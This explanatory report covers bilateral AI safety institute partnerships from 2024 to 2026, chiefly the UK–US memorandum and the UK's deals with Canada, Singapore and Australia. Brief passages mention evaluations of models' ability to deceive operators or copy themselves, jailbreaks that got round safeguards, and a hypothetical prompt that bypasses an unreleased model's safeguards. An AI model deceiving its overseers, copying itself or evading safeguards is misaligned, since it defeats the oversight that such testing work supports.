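# Bilateral partnerships between national AI safety institutes, 2024–2025

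## What national AI safety institutes are and how they came to cooperate

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models (the trained software behind products such as ChatGPT) and researches their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and Canada followed within about a year. In April 2024 governments began making bilateral agreements under which the two sides planned to share information and methods and, in some cases, to test the same model. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

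### How an institute works

An institute's work starts with access to a model. In most countries it cannot compel a company to provide one, so access is voluntary. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the institute's remit, acknowledged that its evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems, meaning the most advanced of their day. The kind of access also varies. Evaluators with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, while white-box access lets them examine the model's internals. They may also receive the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treats these differences as pivotal to how effective a test can be.

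Next comes the evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer builds in to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The UK Government named four areas for its institute's early tests:

- abilities that could help a malicious actor, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry
- harms to society, such as manipulation and bias
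- the strength of the safeguards
- loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

A year later Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, described its methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length through scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, researchers give novices or students the AI system and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024.

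The institute then reports to officials and the developer, and publishes some of its findings. Its first public results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), all five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), and none could complete more complex, time-consuming tasks without human oversight. Many findings never become public because, as Ilott and Leung explained, the results often contain sensitive material.

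The UK Government wrote in the founding paper that its institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. The institute's evaluations have no pass mark. The early institutes elsewhere also lack regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the British, American and Japanese bodies together as technical government institutions. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the report, listed the absence of regulatory powers among the common traits. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which does similar technical work but can also demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act.

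Observers disagree about how much a test without legal force is worth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in May 2024 that the UK institute could see a model only if the company consented, and that current evaluation practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was more hopeful. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), it compared the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests cars and awards star ratings, and imagined companies advertising that their models had passed. That comparison fits poorly with the UK institute's policy. Ilott and Leung said that its tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses a model. Partnerships do not remove the objection about consent, because a second institute that wants to test the same unreleased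 model also needs the company's agreement.

### Bletchley Park and the five founding dates

The first public promise of cooperation came at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British institute on 26 October (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute opened on 2 November within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April.

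On 1 November 2023, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo told the summit that her country would launch an institute under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In the same speech, she committed the new institute to a formal partnership with the UK's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US to Launch its Own AI Safety Institute* (2023). Her department's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), also included a plan to "align and coordinate" work with the British institute.

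A day later, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed two partnerships as already agreed, one with the US institute and one with the Government of Singapore. Both claims need some qualification. The US institute had been announced only a day earlier, and the two countries signed a memorandum the following April. In her prepared *Remarks*, Raimondo called the memorandum the culmination of a commitment made at Bletchley. Singapore had no safety institute, and its minister Josephine Teo said that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, would work with the UK institute on tools for evaluating frontier models.

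The summit also produced a broader commitment when leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies on the second day. The UK Government, as chair, published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned to share the results of their evaluations with other countries where a model would be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". This condition leaves each government to judge what it can safely pass on. They also planned to explore staff exchanges, arrange joint research and work towards shared testing methods and, in due course, shared standards. The later bilateral deals include similar items.

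Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), published by the economy ministry, METI, lists the institute's main provisional tasks as cooperation with the American and British institutes and research on evaluation criteria, standards and methods. The list does not include testing companies' unreleased models. Singapore followed on 22 May 2024, when IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

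Canada launched the last of the five institutes on 12 November 2024. It sits within the federal innovation department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Its research is split between the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds projects that scientists propose, and the National Research Council, which carries out work that the government directs, including projects with institutes abroad. A senior official told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that the government had not yet decided whether to assess models before release. The five institutes therefore had more in common in name than in function, and one that tests unreleased models can offer its partners something different from one that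 mainly studies methods.

### Why a government would want a partner

Few people can test frontier models, and governments must compete for them with AI companies that have far more money. The British institute was unusually well funded. The UK Government claimed that its initial £100 million for the Taskforce was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. Even so, the AI Safety Institute in London said in its third progress report that it had hired 23 technical researchers after almost eight months of operation, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. For a country with a smaller budget, borrowing a partner's tools and staff may be the quickest way to gain any testing capability.

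Of the ten companies at the Bletchley session, eight are American, Mistral AI is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group. The governments there accepted a role in seeing that models developed "within their countries" are externally evaluated and that the results are passed on to the countries where those models would be deployed. Applied literally, that arrangement makes the US government the source of most results and nearly every other government a recipient, so Washington is the natural first choice of partner. The UK could offer evaluation capacity in return, since its Taskforce had spent several months building what ministers described as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models.

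American officials also had an interest in shaping common safety practices. CSIS pointed out that practices that spread internationally will mainly affect US companies, because almost all the developers of the largest models are American. The EU's AI Office, for example, had until 2 May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for such developers. A government that helps shape shared methods early is more likely to see its own approach adopted.

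Partners can also avoid doing the same work twice. Several institutes may want to examine the same handful of models, and CSIS argued that coordinating roles would save them time, staff and money. *AI Safety Institutes* raises the possibility of countries specialising in particular areas of testing. Some repetition is still useful, because when two teams test a model separately and reach the same answer, each gains a check on its method.

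Another motive for cooperation was the desire for common standards. Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council (2024), noted that specialists had not agreed on how to distinguish "frontier", "advanced" and "general purpose" models, or on what counts as red-teaming. If governments settle such questions separately, a company may have to prove its product safe by many different measures, which CSIS described as inefficient and often prohibitively costly. Ilott and Leung stressed that countries can respond quickly together to a dangerous model only if they have agreed beforehand which harms worry them and how to detect them.

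Cooperation takes up the time of scarce staff, though it is meant to save it. Information about a model's abilities can be commercially sensitive or bear on national security, and legal mandates differ, so one institute may hold information that it cannot pass to another. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) reports that coordination is also harder because each country organises the work differently. The UK, for instance, combines policy and technical decisions in one ministry, while Japan's Cabinet Office and several ministries issue directives to a separate institute.

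### The bilateral deals and the Network

The bilateral partnerships developed alongside the international network of AI safety institutes but began before it. The UK and US signed the first, a memorandum, in April 2024, and at the signing Raimondo said she expected further partnerships to help create a global network. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the outcome of that month's summit in South Korea, records the "shared ambition" to build one that the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared on 21 May 2024. They wrote that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Australia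 and Kenya as members. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not members, while Kenya joined without having signed. Governments wrote some of the later bilateral agreements to support the Network, so a partnership from late 2024 may be partly a basis for joint work among its members, whereas the Network did not yet exist when the UK and US signed theirs.

### Telling the deals apart

Officials call nearly all these arrangements partnerships, but they take different forms. Some are memoranda in which governments state what they intend to do. In other cases, ministers issued a statement, or two countries published a pair of technical documents without signing anything comparable. It also matters who made the agreement. A minister can speak for a government's policy but may leave office soon afterwards, while an agreement between the institutes makes the people who would do the testing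 responsible for it.

Promises worded with "plan to", "explore" or "where appropriate" leave a government free to do little without breaking its word, whereas a government can visibly break a promise to run at least one joint test or to spend a stated sum. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the British and American institutes had already carried out several joint testing exercises, but readers outside government can examine only those whose results the institutes published.

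## The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. They signed it in Washington, according to Reuters' *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024). Each minister ran the department responsible for her country's AI safety institute, so each could direct her institute's work under the memorandum. Elizabeth Kelly was then director of the American institute, and Ian Hogarth chaired the British one.

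The partnership took effect immediately. In a written statement to the House of Commons on 16 April, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan reported that the institutes were already working to align their scientific approaches. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made the same statement in the Lords.

The two institutes were at different stages. Donelan could point to evaluations her institute was already running. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024) described the American institute as still in its initial stages.

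### The published commitments

The day after the signing, the UK government published a two-part list of commitments in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The overall aim is an "interoperable" programme of work, which implies that each institute keeps its own programme but designs it to fit with the other's. The list then gives five activities for the institutes and a plan for work with other countries, all without deadlines.

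The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. For a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a shared method would specify which tasks to set, how many attempts the model gets and what counts as success. Shared infrastructure would let either institute run the test on its own computers. Shared processes might cover when each team reports its findings to the developer. A demanding measure of success would be whether one institute could rerun the other's test and explain any difference in the scores. The governments set no such standard, so they could also cite regular meetings as progress.

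The plan to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" is the only commitment that specifies a number. People outside the company can already use such a model, so the institutes could meet this commitment without asking a developer for an unreleased system. The wording does not require them to publish anything. Their published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 went beyond this commitment because the institutes examined both models before release.

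Joint technical research has two purposes in the list. The first is to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models, which a published paper by researchers from both institutes would do. The second is "sociotechnical policy alignment", which seems to mean bringing the two countries' policies closer together on how AI systems affect people and institutions. That would be harder to demonstrate, and researchers could not achieve it alone, because ministers and legislators decide policy.

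The two governments also remained committed, "individually and jointly", to developing similar collaborations with other countries. A single further agreement by either government would satisfy that wording, as the UK's later arrangements with Canada and Singapore do. The UK and the US also intended to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing and for the development, deployment and use of frontier models. They could do so by taking part in that work, but setting a standard would require the consent of countries that had not signed the memorandum. Donelan told the Commons that the work would proceed both bilaterally and in wider forums, including the Seoul summit the following month.

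### Staff exchanges

Officials described the plan for staff exchanges in different ways. The UK government's press release, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), first lists "expert personnel exchanges" among the means by which the institutes would develop shared capabilities, but later says only that the institutes intend to explore them. The US Department of Commerce's version, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, contains the same difference. The British institute's own web page, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, summarizes the deal more strongly, saying it would "enable expert talent transfers". Lawyers at Faegre Drinker wrote that the partnership would include secondments, which are temporary postings to another employer.

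The cautious version is the most reliable guide to what the governments signed, because both the official summary of the memorandum and Donelan's statement to Parliament use the verb "explore". The institutes could keep that promise by discussing exchanges and deciding against them. For an actual exchange, the two employers would have to settle who paid the salary, which sensitive material the visitor could see and whose confidentiality rules applied. The lending institute would also lose scarce expertise. Sending two of the British institute's 23 technical researchers to the US would have removed nearly a tenth of that team.

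Neither government specified how many people would go, how long they would stay or when the plan would start. The April 2024 announcements are therefore evidence of an intention, but they do not show whether anyone from one institute later worked at the other.

### What contracts allow the institutes to share

Both press releases promised that the two countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. According to the published summary of the memorandum, the institutes intend to share information across the breadth of their activities, but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

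Laws and regulations may restrict the transfer of classified material or personal data. Contracts can also limit sharing, particularly for unreleased models. Companies grant access to these models voluntarily, so they can attach terms, and they have good commercial reasons to ask for confidentiality. The terms may limit who can use the model, who can read the results and when anyone can discuss them. Unless the contract makes an exception for the partner institute, these limits apply to its staff as they would to any other outsider.

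If British testers found a prompt that reliably bypassed the safeguards of an unreleased model, their American colleagues would want to know, especially if they were about to test the same model. But if the contract with the developer let only the developer and the British institute see the finding, the testers would have to ask the company for permission to share it or wait until the restriction lapsed. They might be able to describe the general technique without naming the model, if the terms allowed it. Refusing to share the prompt would not breach the memorandum, since the condition covers this case. The developer could enforce its contract in court, whereas the American government could not enforce the memorandum.

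The institutes can more easily exchange material they produce themselves, such as test questions, software and lessons about method, provided that no supplier's contract or security rule prevents it. Results from a publicly accessible model should also raise fewer problems, so such a model is a sensible choice for a first joint exercise.

On its web page, the AI Safety Institute also described the deal as one to "share model access". The published commitments do not include this promise, and the institutes still needed the developer's consent. A developer can allow sharing by giving both institutes access, or by letting them exchange findings under its contract. The memorandum's practical reach therefore depended heavily on the institutes' access agreements with developers.

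### Why the memorandum is not legally binding

Governments use a memorandum of understanding to record their plans in writing without the legal force of a treaty. The UK government's *Treaties and MOUs* (2022), guidance from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, distinguishes the two mainly by whether the governments intend to create legally binding obligations. It rules out a hybrid and warns officials against using "agreement" or "undertaking" in a memorandum. Lord Purvis, a Liberal Democrat peer, read parts of the guidance to the House of Lords in May 2022, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022).

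The choice of verbs follows from this. Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, recommended in his presentation *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (2024) that drafters write "will" where a treaty would use "shall" and frame provisions as expressions of intent. His examples of suitable wording include "intend to", which introduces nearly every activity in the published summary of the AI memorandum. If the institutes had never run a joint test, the two governments would have failed to carry out a stated intention, but neither would have broken international law.

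Ministers and officials described the memorandum less carefully. Donelan called it "this agreement" in the press release, and the AI Safety Institute called it a "landmark agreement". This wording can mislead the public about how firm the promises are, but it does not make the memorandum a treaty, because its status depends on what the governments intended when they signed.

A memorandum was an ordinary choice for this subject. Foreign Office guidance, quoted in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022), recommends memoranda for technical matters and for detailed provisions that change frequently. The guidance also mentions defence or technology matters where documents need to be classified. Methods for testing AI models are technical and change quickly, and some of the work relates to national security.

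A memorandum also spares a government the procedure for treaties, which ministers must normally lay before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a guide to Commons procedure, describes memoranda as making "political not legal commitments" and confirms that the government need not notify Parliament of them. The AI memorandum could therefore take effect on signature, and Donelan made her statement two weeks later by choice.

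Such a deal depends mostly on politics and self-interest. The US State Department says in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that an instrument without legal force "may carry significant moral or political weight". Two ministers had promised cooperation in public, so abandoning it would have been embarrassing. Each institute also had a reason to share its methods if it wanted the other's in return. These pressures weaken when a government's priorities change. Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords in April 2026 that the government treats memoranda "like other expressions of Government policy" (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026). A later government can let a memorandum lapse, much as it can revise a policy.

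The partnership survived its first change of government, when Labour took office in London in July 2024. Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, met Raimondo on the margins of a G7 meeting in Rome, and the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting* refers to their departments' "ongoing collaboration on AI safety". An official readout is weak evidence of how much work was under way, but it shows that the new minister had not dropped the project. The change of administration in Washington in 2025 was a harder test, and the two governments later reworded the partnership.

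### The full text, the budget and the end date

The note on GOV.UK "summarises key elements" of the memorandum but does not reproduce it. Donelan's statement to Parliament lists nearly the same elements. It is unclear whether the British government has since released the full text, for example in answer to a freedom of information request.

The UK government had no general duty to publish the memorandum. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee complained in 2022 that the UK had no central repository of signed memoranda. The public learns that a memorandum exists only if the government makes a statement in Parliament, issues a press notice or publishes something online, and even then the text may stay unpublished. The government did all three for the AI memorandum but released only a summary. Chapman's answer says ministers may keep a memorandum confidential because its content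 is sensitive or because the other signatory wishes it. Neither government has publicly said that either reason applies to the AI memorandum.

American law could have provided a second route to the memorandum's text. In 2022, Congress amended the Case-Zablocki Act to require the Secretary of State to send it the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* states that an instrument qualifies only if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The change took effect in September 2023, about seven months before the signing. It is uncertain whether the State Department placed the AI memorandum in this category.

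The two governments stated no budget, end date or review in the summary, the press releases or Donelan's statement. The full text may contain some of these terms, but the published material doesn't show whether the deal has a fixed term or whether officials must ever report on how well it is working. Without a stated budget, each institute presumably had to pay for its share from its existing funds. One of Hill's sample clauses keeps a memorandum in operation until either side gives six months' written notice. The UK's 2022 memorandum with Rwanda on asylum seekers, which the government published in full on the day it announced the scheme, had a renewable five-year term and provided for a joint committee to monitor how the two countries applied it.

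### How the deal was received

Donelan and Raimondo defended the timing in a joint Reuters interview, carried by Insurance Journal as *US, Britain Announce Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety, Testing* (2024). Donelan argued that the governments had to act quickly because companies were about to release much more capable models. She also spoke of "dividing and conquering", with the partners specialising in particular areas. The published list assigns no area to either institute, so outsiders could not check how far the partners divided the work.

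Industry and the specialist press mostly presented the memorandum as part of existing policy. *The UK and US Announce a Partnership to Safety Test AI* (2024), by the British technology trade body techUK, describes it as formalising the cooperation announced at Bletchley Park. FedScoop, an American outlet that covers government technology, presented it as part of the Biden administration's commitment to work with other countries on regulating AI. "Regulating" overstates what the governments published, since none of the commitments imposes a rule on a company.

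The memorandum's main weakness is that it gave neither institute a new power to demand access to a model. Raimondo argued that the partnership would help the institutes understand AI systems better, run more robust evaluations and issue more rigorous guidance. Cooperation could plausibly improve the tests in this way, but this does not resolve the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection about company consent.

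The choice of a memorandum was open to a different criticism, which peers had already made of the Rwanda arrangement. The International Agreements Committee objected that the Rwanda memorandum's promises were unenforceable and that Parliament had no chance to examine them beforehand. Lord Goldsmith, replying for the government in the 2022 debate, defended the form because it let the two countries adjust technical details quickly. His defence is more convincing for AI testing than for asylum, because the published AI commitments concern cooperation between two public bodies, whereas the Rwanda memorandum contained protections that people whom the UK might send abroad could not rely on in court. The committee's complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss. It had long argued that the government should send it significant memoranda for review, and the AI memorandum had already been in effect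 for 15 days when Donelan made her statement to the Commons.

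## The UK's agreements with Canada, Singapore and others

Seven weeks after she signed the memorandum with the US, Donelan announced a partnership with Canada in a joint statement with François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry. They issued it on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two governments announced "their intent to advance collaboration" and said they would settle the details later, "including by working toward a Memorandum of Understanding".

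Officials gave this document several names. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published nearly the same text under a more accurate title, *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The UK government called the arrangement a "strategic framework" on a summary page. Hogarth, chair of the UK AI Security Institute, called it an "initial partnership" in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

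The ministers referred to the two countries' "respective AI Safety Institutes", but Canada's did not open until almost six months later. They expected to work out the details of their cooperation as Canada announced more about its plans.

### What the Canadian statement promised

The ministers said the two countries would "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". This is firmer than the US memorandum's plan to explore exchanges, but the ministers again gave no numbers or dates.

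The promise on computing was more specific. The British institute had priority access to part of the UK AI Research Resource, a national pool of supercomputing capacity for AI research, and would share its allocation with the Canadian institute for their joint research. Canadian researchers would not get general access to British supercomputers, so the offer was useful only once the two institutes had a joint project to run.

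The UK and Canada had already signed a separate memorandum on computing, which the UK government published in January 2024 as *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*. They planned to explore access to computing capacity, its environmental impact, shared research projects and training. They left resources and timing to be decided later, and the memorandum was not legally binding and created no financial obligations.

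The ministers also announced that the British and Canadian institutes intended to work with the American one on "systemic AI safety". Most of the British institute's early work examined the models themselves. Systemic research studies the hospitals, markets, workplaces and other parts of society that use AI, and how to make them more resilient. To limit the spread of fake images, for example, a systemic project might change how social media platforms handle them instead of changing the model that generates them.

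The governments also expected their institutes to contribute to future editions of the international scientific report on AI safety, for which the British institute provided the secretariat, and they planned to regularly exchange information about safety standards.

### The memorandum that did not follow

The UK and Canada do not appear to have signed a memorandum on AI safety by October 2026. They came closest to renewing their promise of one in June 2025, when prime ministers Keir Starmer and Mark Carney met in Ottawa. The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) describes a planned "partnership agreement" to strengthen the existing collaboration between the institutes. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) announced the same plan. In the same passage, the leaders used "MOUs" for separate deals with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, but not for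 the institutes' agreement.

A memorandum signed later that year is easy to confuse with the one the ministers had promised. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Ian Murray, the British minister for digital government, signed it in Montréal on 9 December 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) gives its subject as digital public service infrastructure. MacAndrew's trade press article, *Canada & UK sign new MOU on AI, quantum, digital partnerships* (2025), has AI in its headline but describes a framework for digital public services and shared data infrastructure.

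In October 2026 the governments renewed the AI partnership with another statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). They chose to prioritise security standards that both countries can recognise, better information-sharing and closer technical cooperation. They also referred to a partnership agreement "first signed in 2024", which overstates what Donelan and Champagne had issued.

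The most substantial change is the plan for information-sharing, under which sensitive reports may now be shared through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, Canada, the US, Australia and New Zealand. A finding about how a model could help with a cyberattack may be too sensitive for an ordinary exchange between research bodies, and the Five Eyes countries already have procedures for handling secret material. A developer's contractual limits on what an institute can pass on still apply.

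### Staff and computing time

The governments weakened their commitment to staff exchanges. In 2024 they said they would put measures in place, but in 2026 they spoke of "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", which suggests that no regular secondment scheme was running. Neither government has published figures, so individual researchers may still have moved between the institutes without any announcement.

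There is slightly more evidence of activity on computing, though it concerns a study visit rather than shared machines. A Canadian delegation toured British facilities from 15 to 18 July 2024, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and met staff of the British institute. According to the UK government's *The AI Compute Connection*, the visitors wanted to learn how the UK bought supercomputers, decided who could use them and dealt with their energy demand. The account does not mention computing time for Canadian researchers.

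Canada's government had also announced C$2 billion that April to build the country's own computing capacity, so Canada had less need for a share of another country's. Computing is not among the three priorities of the renewed partnership.

### The systemic safety grants

The research programme went ahead as a British one. At the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024, two days after the Canadian statement, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants. The UK government's press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, lists the planned delivery partners as the public funding body UK Research and Innovation and the Alan Turing Institute, both British. The British institute would only "aim to collaborate" with institutes abroad. Champagne contributed a quotation about Canada's record in AI governance but offered no money or staff.

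The rules also favoured researchers based in the UK. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) required applicants to be in the UK, although their teams could include people from other countries. The institute opened applications on 15 October 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* repeated that international partners were welcome. Canada launched its institute four weeks later, so it could not have helped design the call.

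The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. The rest of the £8.5 million was to follow in further phases, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. It is unclear whether the government ran those later phases.

Over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82. A panel of experts assessed those, and the UK AI Security Institute chose the final 20, which it announced on 3 April 2025. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* credits two parts of UK Research and Innovation with leading the assessment and does not mention the American or Canadian institutes.

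The winners included a study of how automation affects machine operators' skills, work on AI agents in telecoms networks, and a project on the privacy risks of models that can work out where a photograph was taken. One team, with researchers from the University of Oxford, McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, was chosen to develop AI agents that check whether information is true. Another team included the Queensland University of Technology in Australia. The list includes no American organisation.

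Canadian academics took part, but there is no public sign that the Canadian or American institute helped to fund or run the programme. The institutes may have exchanged advice informally, but that would fall well short of the "joint programme of research" that the UK government advertised on its summary page in May 2024.

### Canada's money for the Alignment Project

Canada's clearest contribution to joint work with the UK was to the Alignment Project, which the 2024 statement did not mention. The project is a fund, led by the British institute, for research into making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. On 30 July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million through the research organisation CIFAR, roughly 3.5 per cent of the fund's initial £15.9 million (about C$29 million). Other backers included Amazon Web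 Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

CIFAR (2025) described Canada's contribution as "up to" C$1 million, "specifically to support" Canadian research. In February 2026 it announced four winning projects. Each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible one-year extension (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year therefore costs C$660,000. Extending all four projects at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so Canada would have to add money or extend only some of them.

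One of the four projects bears directly on how institutes test models. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting statistical methods for rare events to language models. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in several million attempts, a tester who tries a few thousand prompts will probably never see it, and two models with very different failure rates may look equally safe. Jiang aims to estimate these probabilities well enough to compare models. The other three projects use game theory to limit harmful behaviour among interacting AI agents, test whether further training can reliably correct a misbehaving model, and generate artificial physics data to study how models learn.

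Besides grants, the fund offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon and support from the British institute's specialists. CIFAR said that the four projects would receive computing resources and expert help. The fund, which was backed by companies and charities, thus seems to have given Canadian researchers some of the computing help that the ministers had planned to provide from a public supercomputer.

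The UK gained a wider pool of talent and backers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Australia's AI safety institute had joined. A government that pays into such a fund can support research without building its own grants system, but it also becomes a co-sponsor with companies whose models the institutes test.

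### The memorandum with Singapore

Singapore and the UK reached a signed agreement more directly. On 6 November 2024 in London, Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, and Peter Kyle, the British Technology Secretary, signed a Memorandum of Cooperation on Collaboration on the Safety of Artificial Intelligence. Singapore already had a designated AI safety institute, which Canada had lacked in May. Singapore and the UK had also signed five memoranda on subjects such as digital trade, cyber security and emerging technologies under their Digital Economy Agreement, which took effect in 2022.

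Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) names four bodies whose existing exchanges the memorandum formalises:

- IMDA, the Singaporean government agency
- the Digital Trust Centre, Singapore's AI safety institute
- the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology
- the British institute

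Each side therefore has both a technical team and a body close to policy. This matters more for Singapore than for the UK, because Singapore's institute is based in a university while IMDA represents the government.

The ministry lists four areas of work. The institutes plan to do joint research on making AI systems safer and managing their risks, to cooperate on international standards, possibly through the Network, and to exchange more information. They also plan to develop testing frameworks that cover an AI system's whole life, from its development to its use by the public. The memorandum "maps out pathways" towards rules for information sharing and intellectual property. Institutes that write a test together need such rules to decide who owns it and whether either may publish it or give it to a third country.

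According to the ministry's summary, the countries' promise on testing covers methods. They did not commit to testing a particular model or to running at least one joint test, which the UK and the US had promised to do. The summary gives no budget or end date, and it is unclear whether either government has published the full text.

The two institutes have worked together since the signing, most visibly through the Network, which Kyle stressed when he signed. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with the American institute in November 2024 and later helped lead larger joint tests. It is hard to say how much the memorandum contributed, because neither government has published an account of work done specifically under it. It may have made it easier to share test material or settle ownership. But Australia also took part in several of the Network's tests, according to the Australian Government's *AI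 safety science*, and it had no memorandum with the British institute at the time.

Two weeks later Singapore made a similar arrangement with the European Union, signed by Joseph Leong, the senior civil servant in Teo's ministry, and Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's digital department. Teo and Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, exchanged the document at a meeting on 20 November 2024. The arrangement links IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre with Viola's department and the EU's AI Office.

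*Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists six areas of cooperation, including joint tests of general-purpose AI models to assess their abilities, limits and risks. This is a more direct promise of testing than the one in the British memorandum's summary. Singapore's EU partner, the AI Office, also differs from its British one because it enforces rules on developers. Singapore gained a working link to a regulator, but the ministry did not claim that Singapore would receive information the AI Office obtains through its legal powers.

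### Inria, Australia and Germany

On 29 February 2024, a month before the UK–US memorandum, the UK AI Security Institute announced that it would work on AI safety research with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. Inria is not an AI safety institute, so the UK–US memorandum was still the first between two such bodies.

The UK added its next partners in 2026, by which time it had a broader political reason to look for them. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said in April that the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She wanted these countries to help shape a technology that the US and China dominate, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall said other governments had become interested after the British institute evaluated Anthropic's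 Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. She denied that the new links would weaken the UK's relationship with the US.

Australia signed a memorandum with the UK on 25 May 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, met in Canberra. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* puts more emphasis on cyberattacks, and on using AI to defend against them, than the 2024 announcements did. The governments planned to share information about models' abilities, research new risks and develop best practice for testing. The wording on staff exchanges is again cautious, as the deal would only "open the door" to them.

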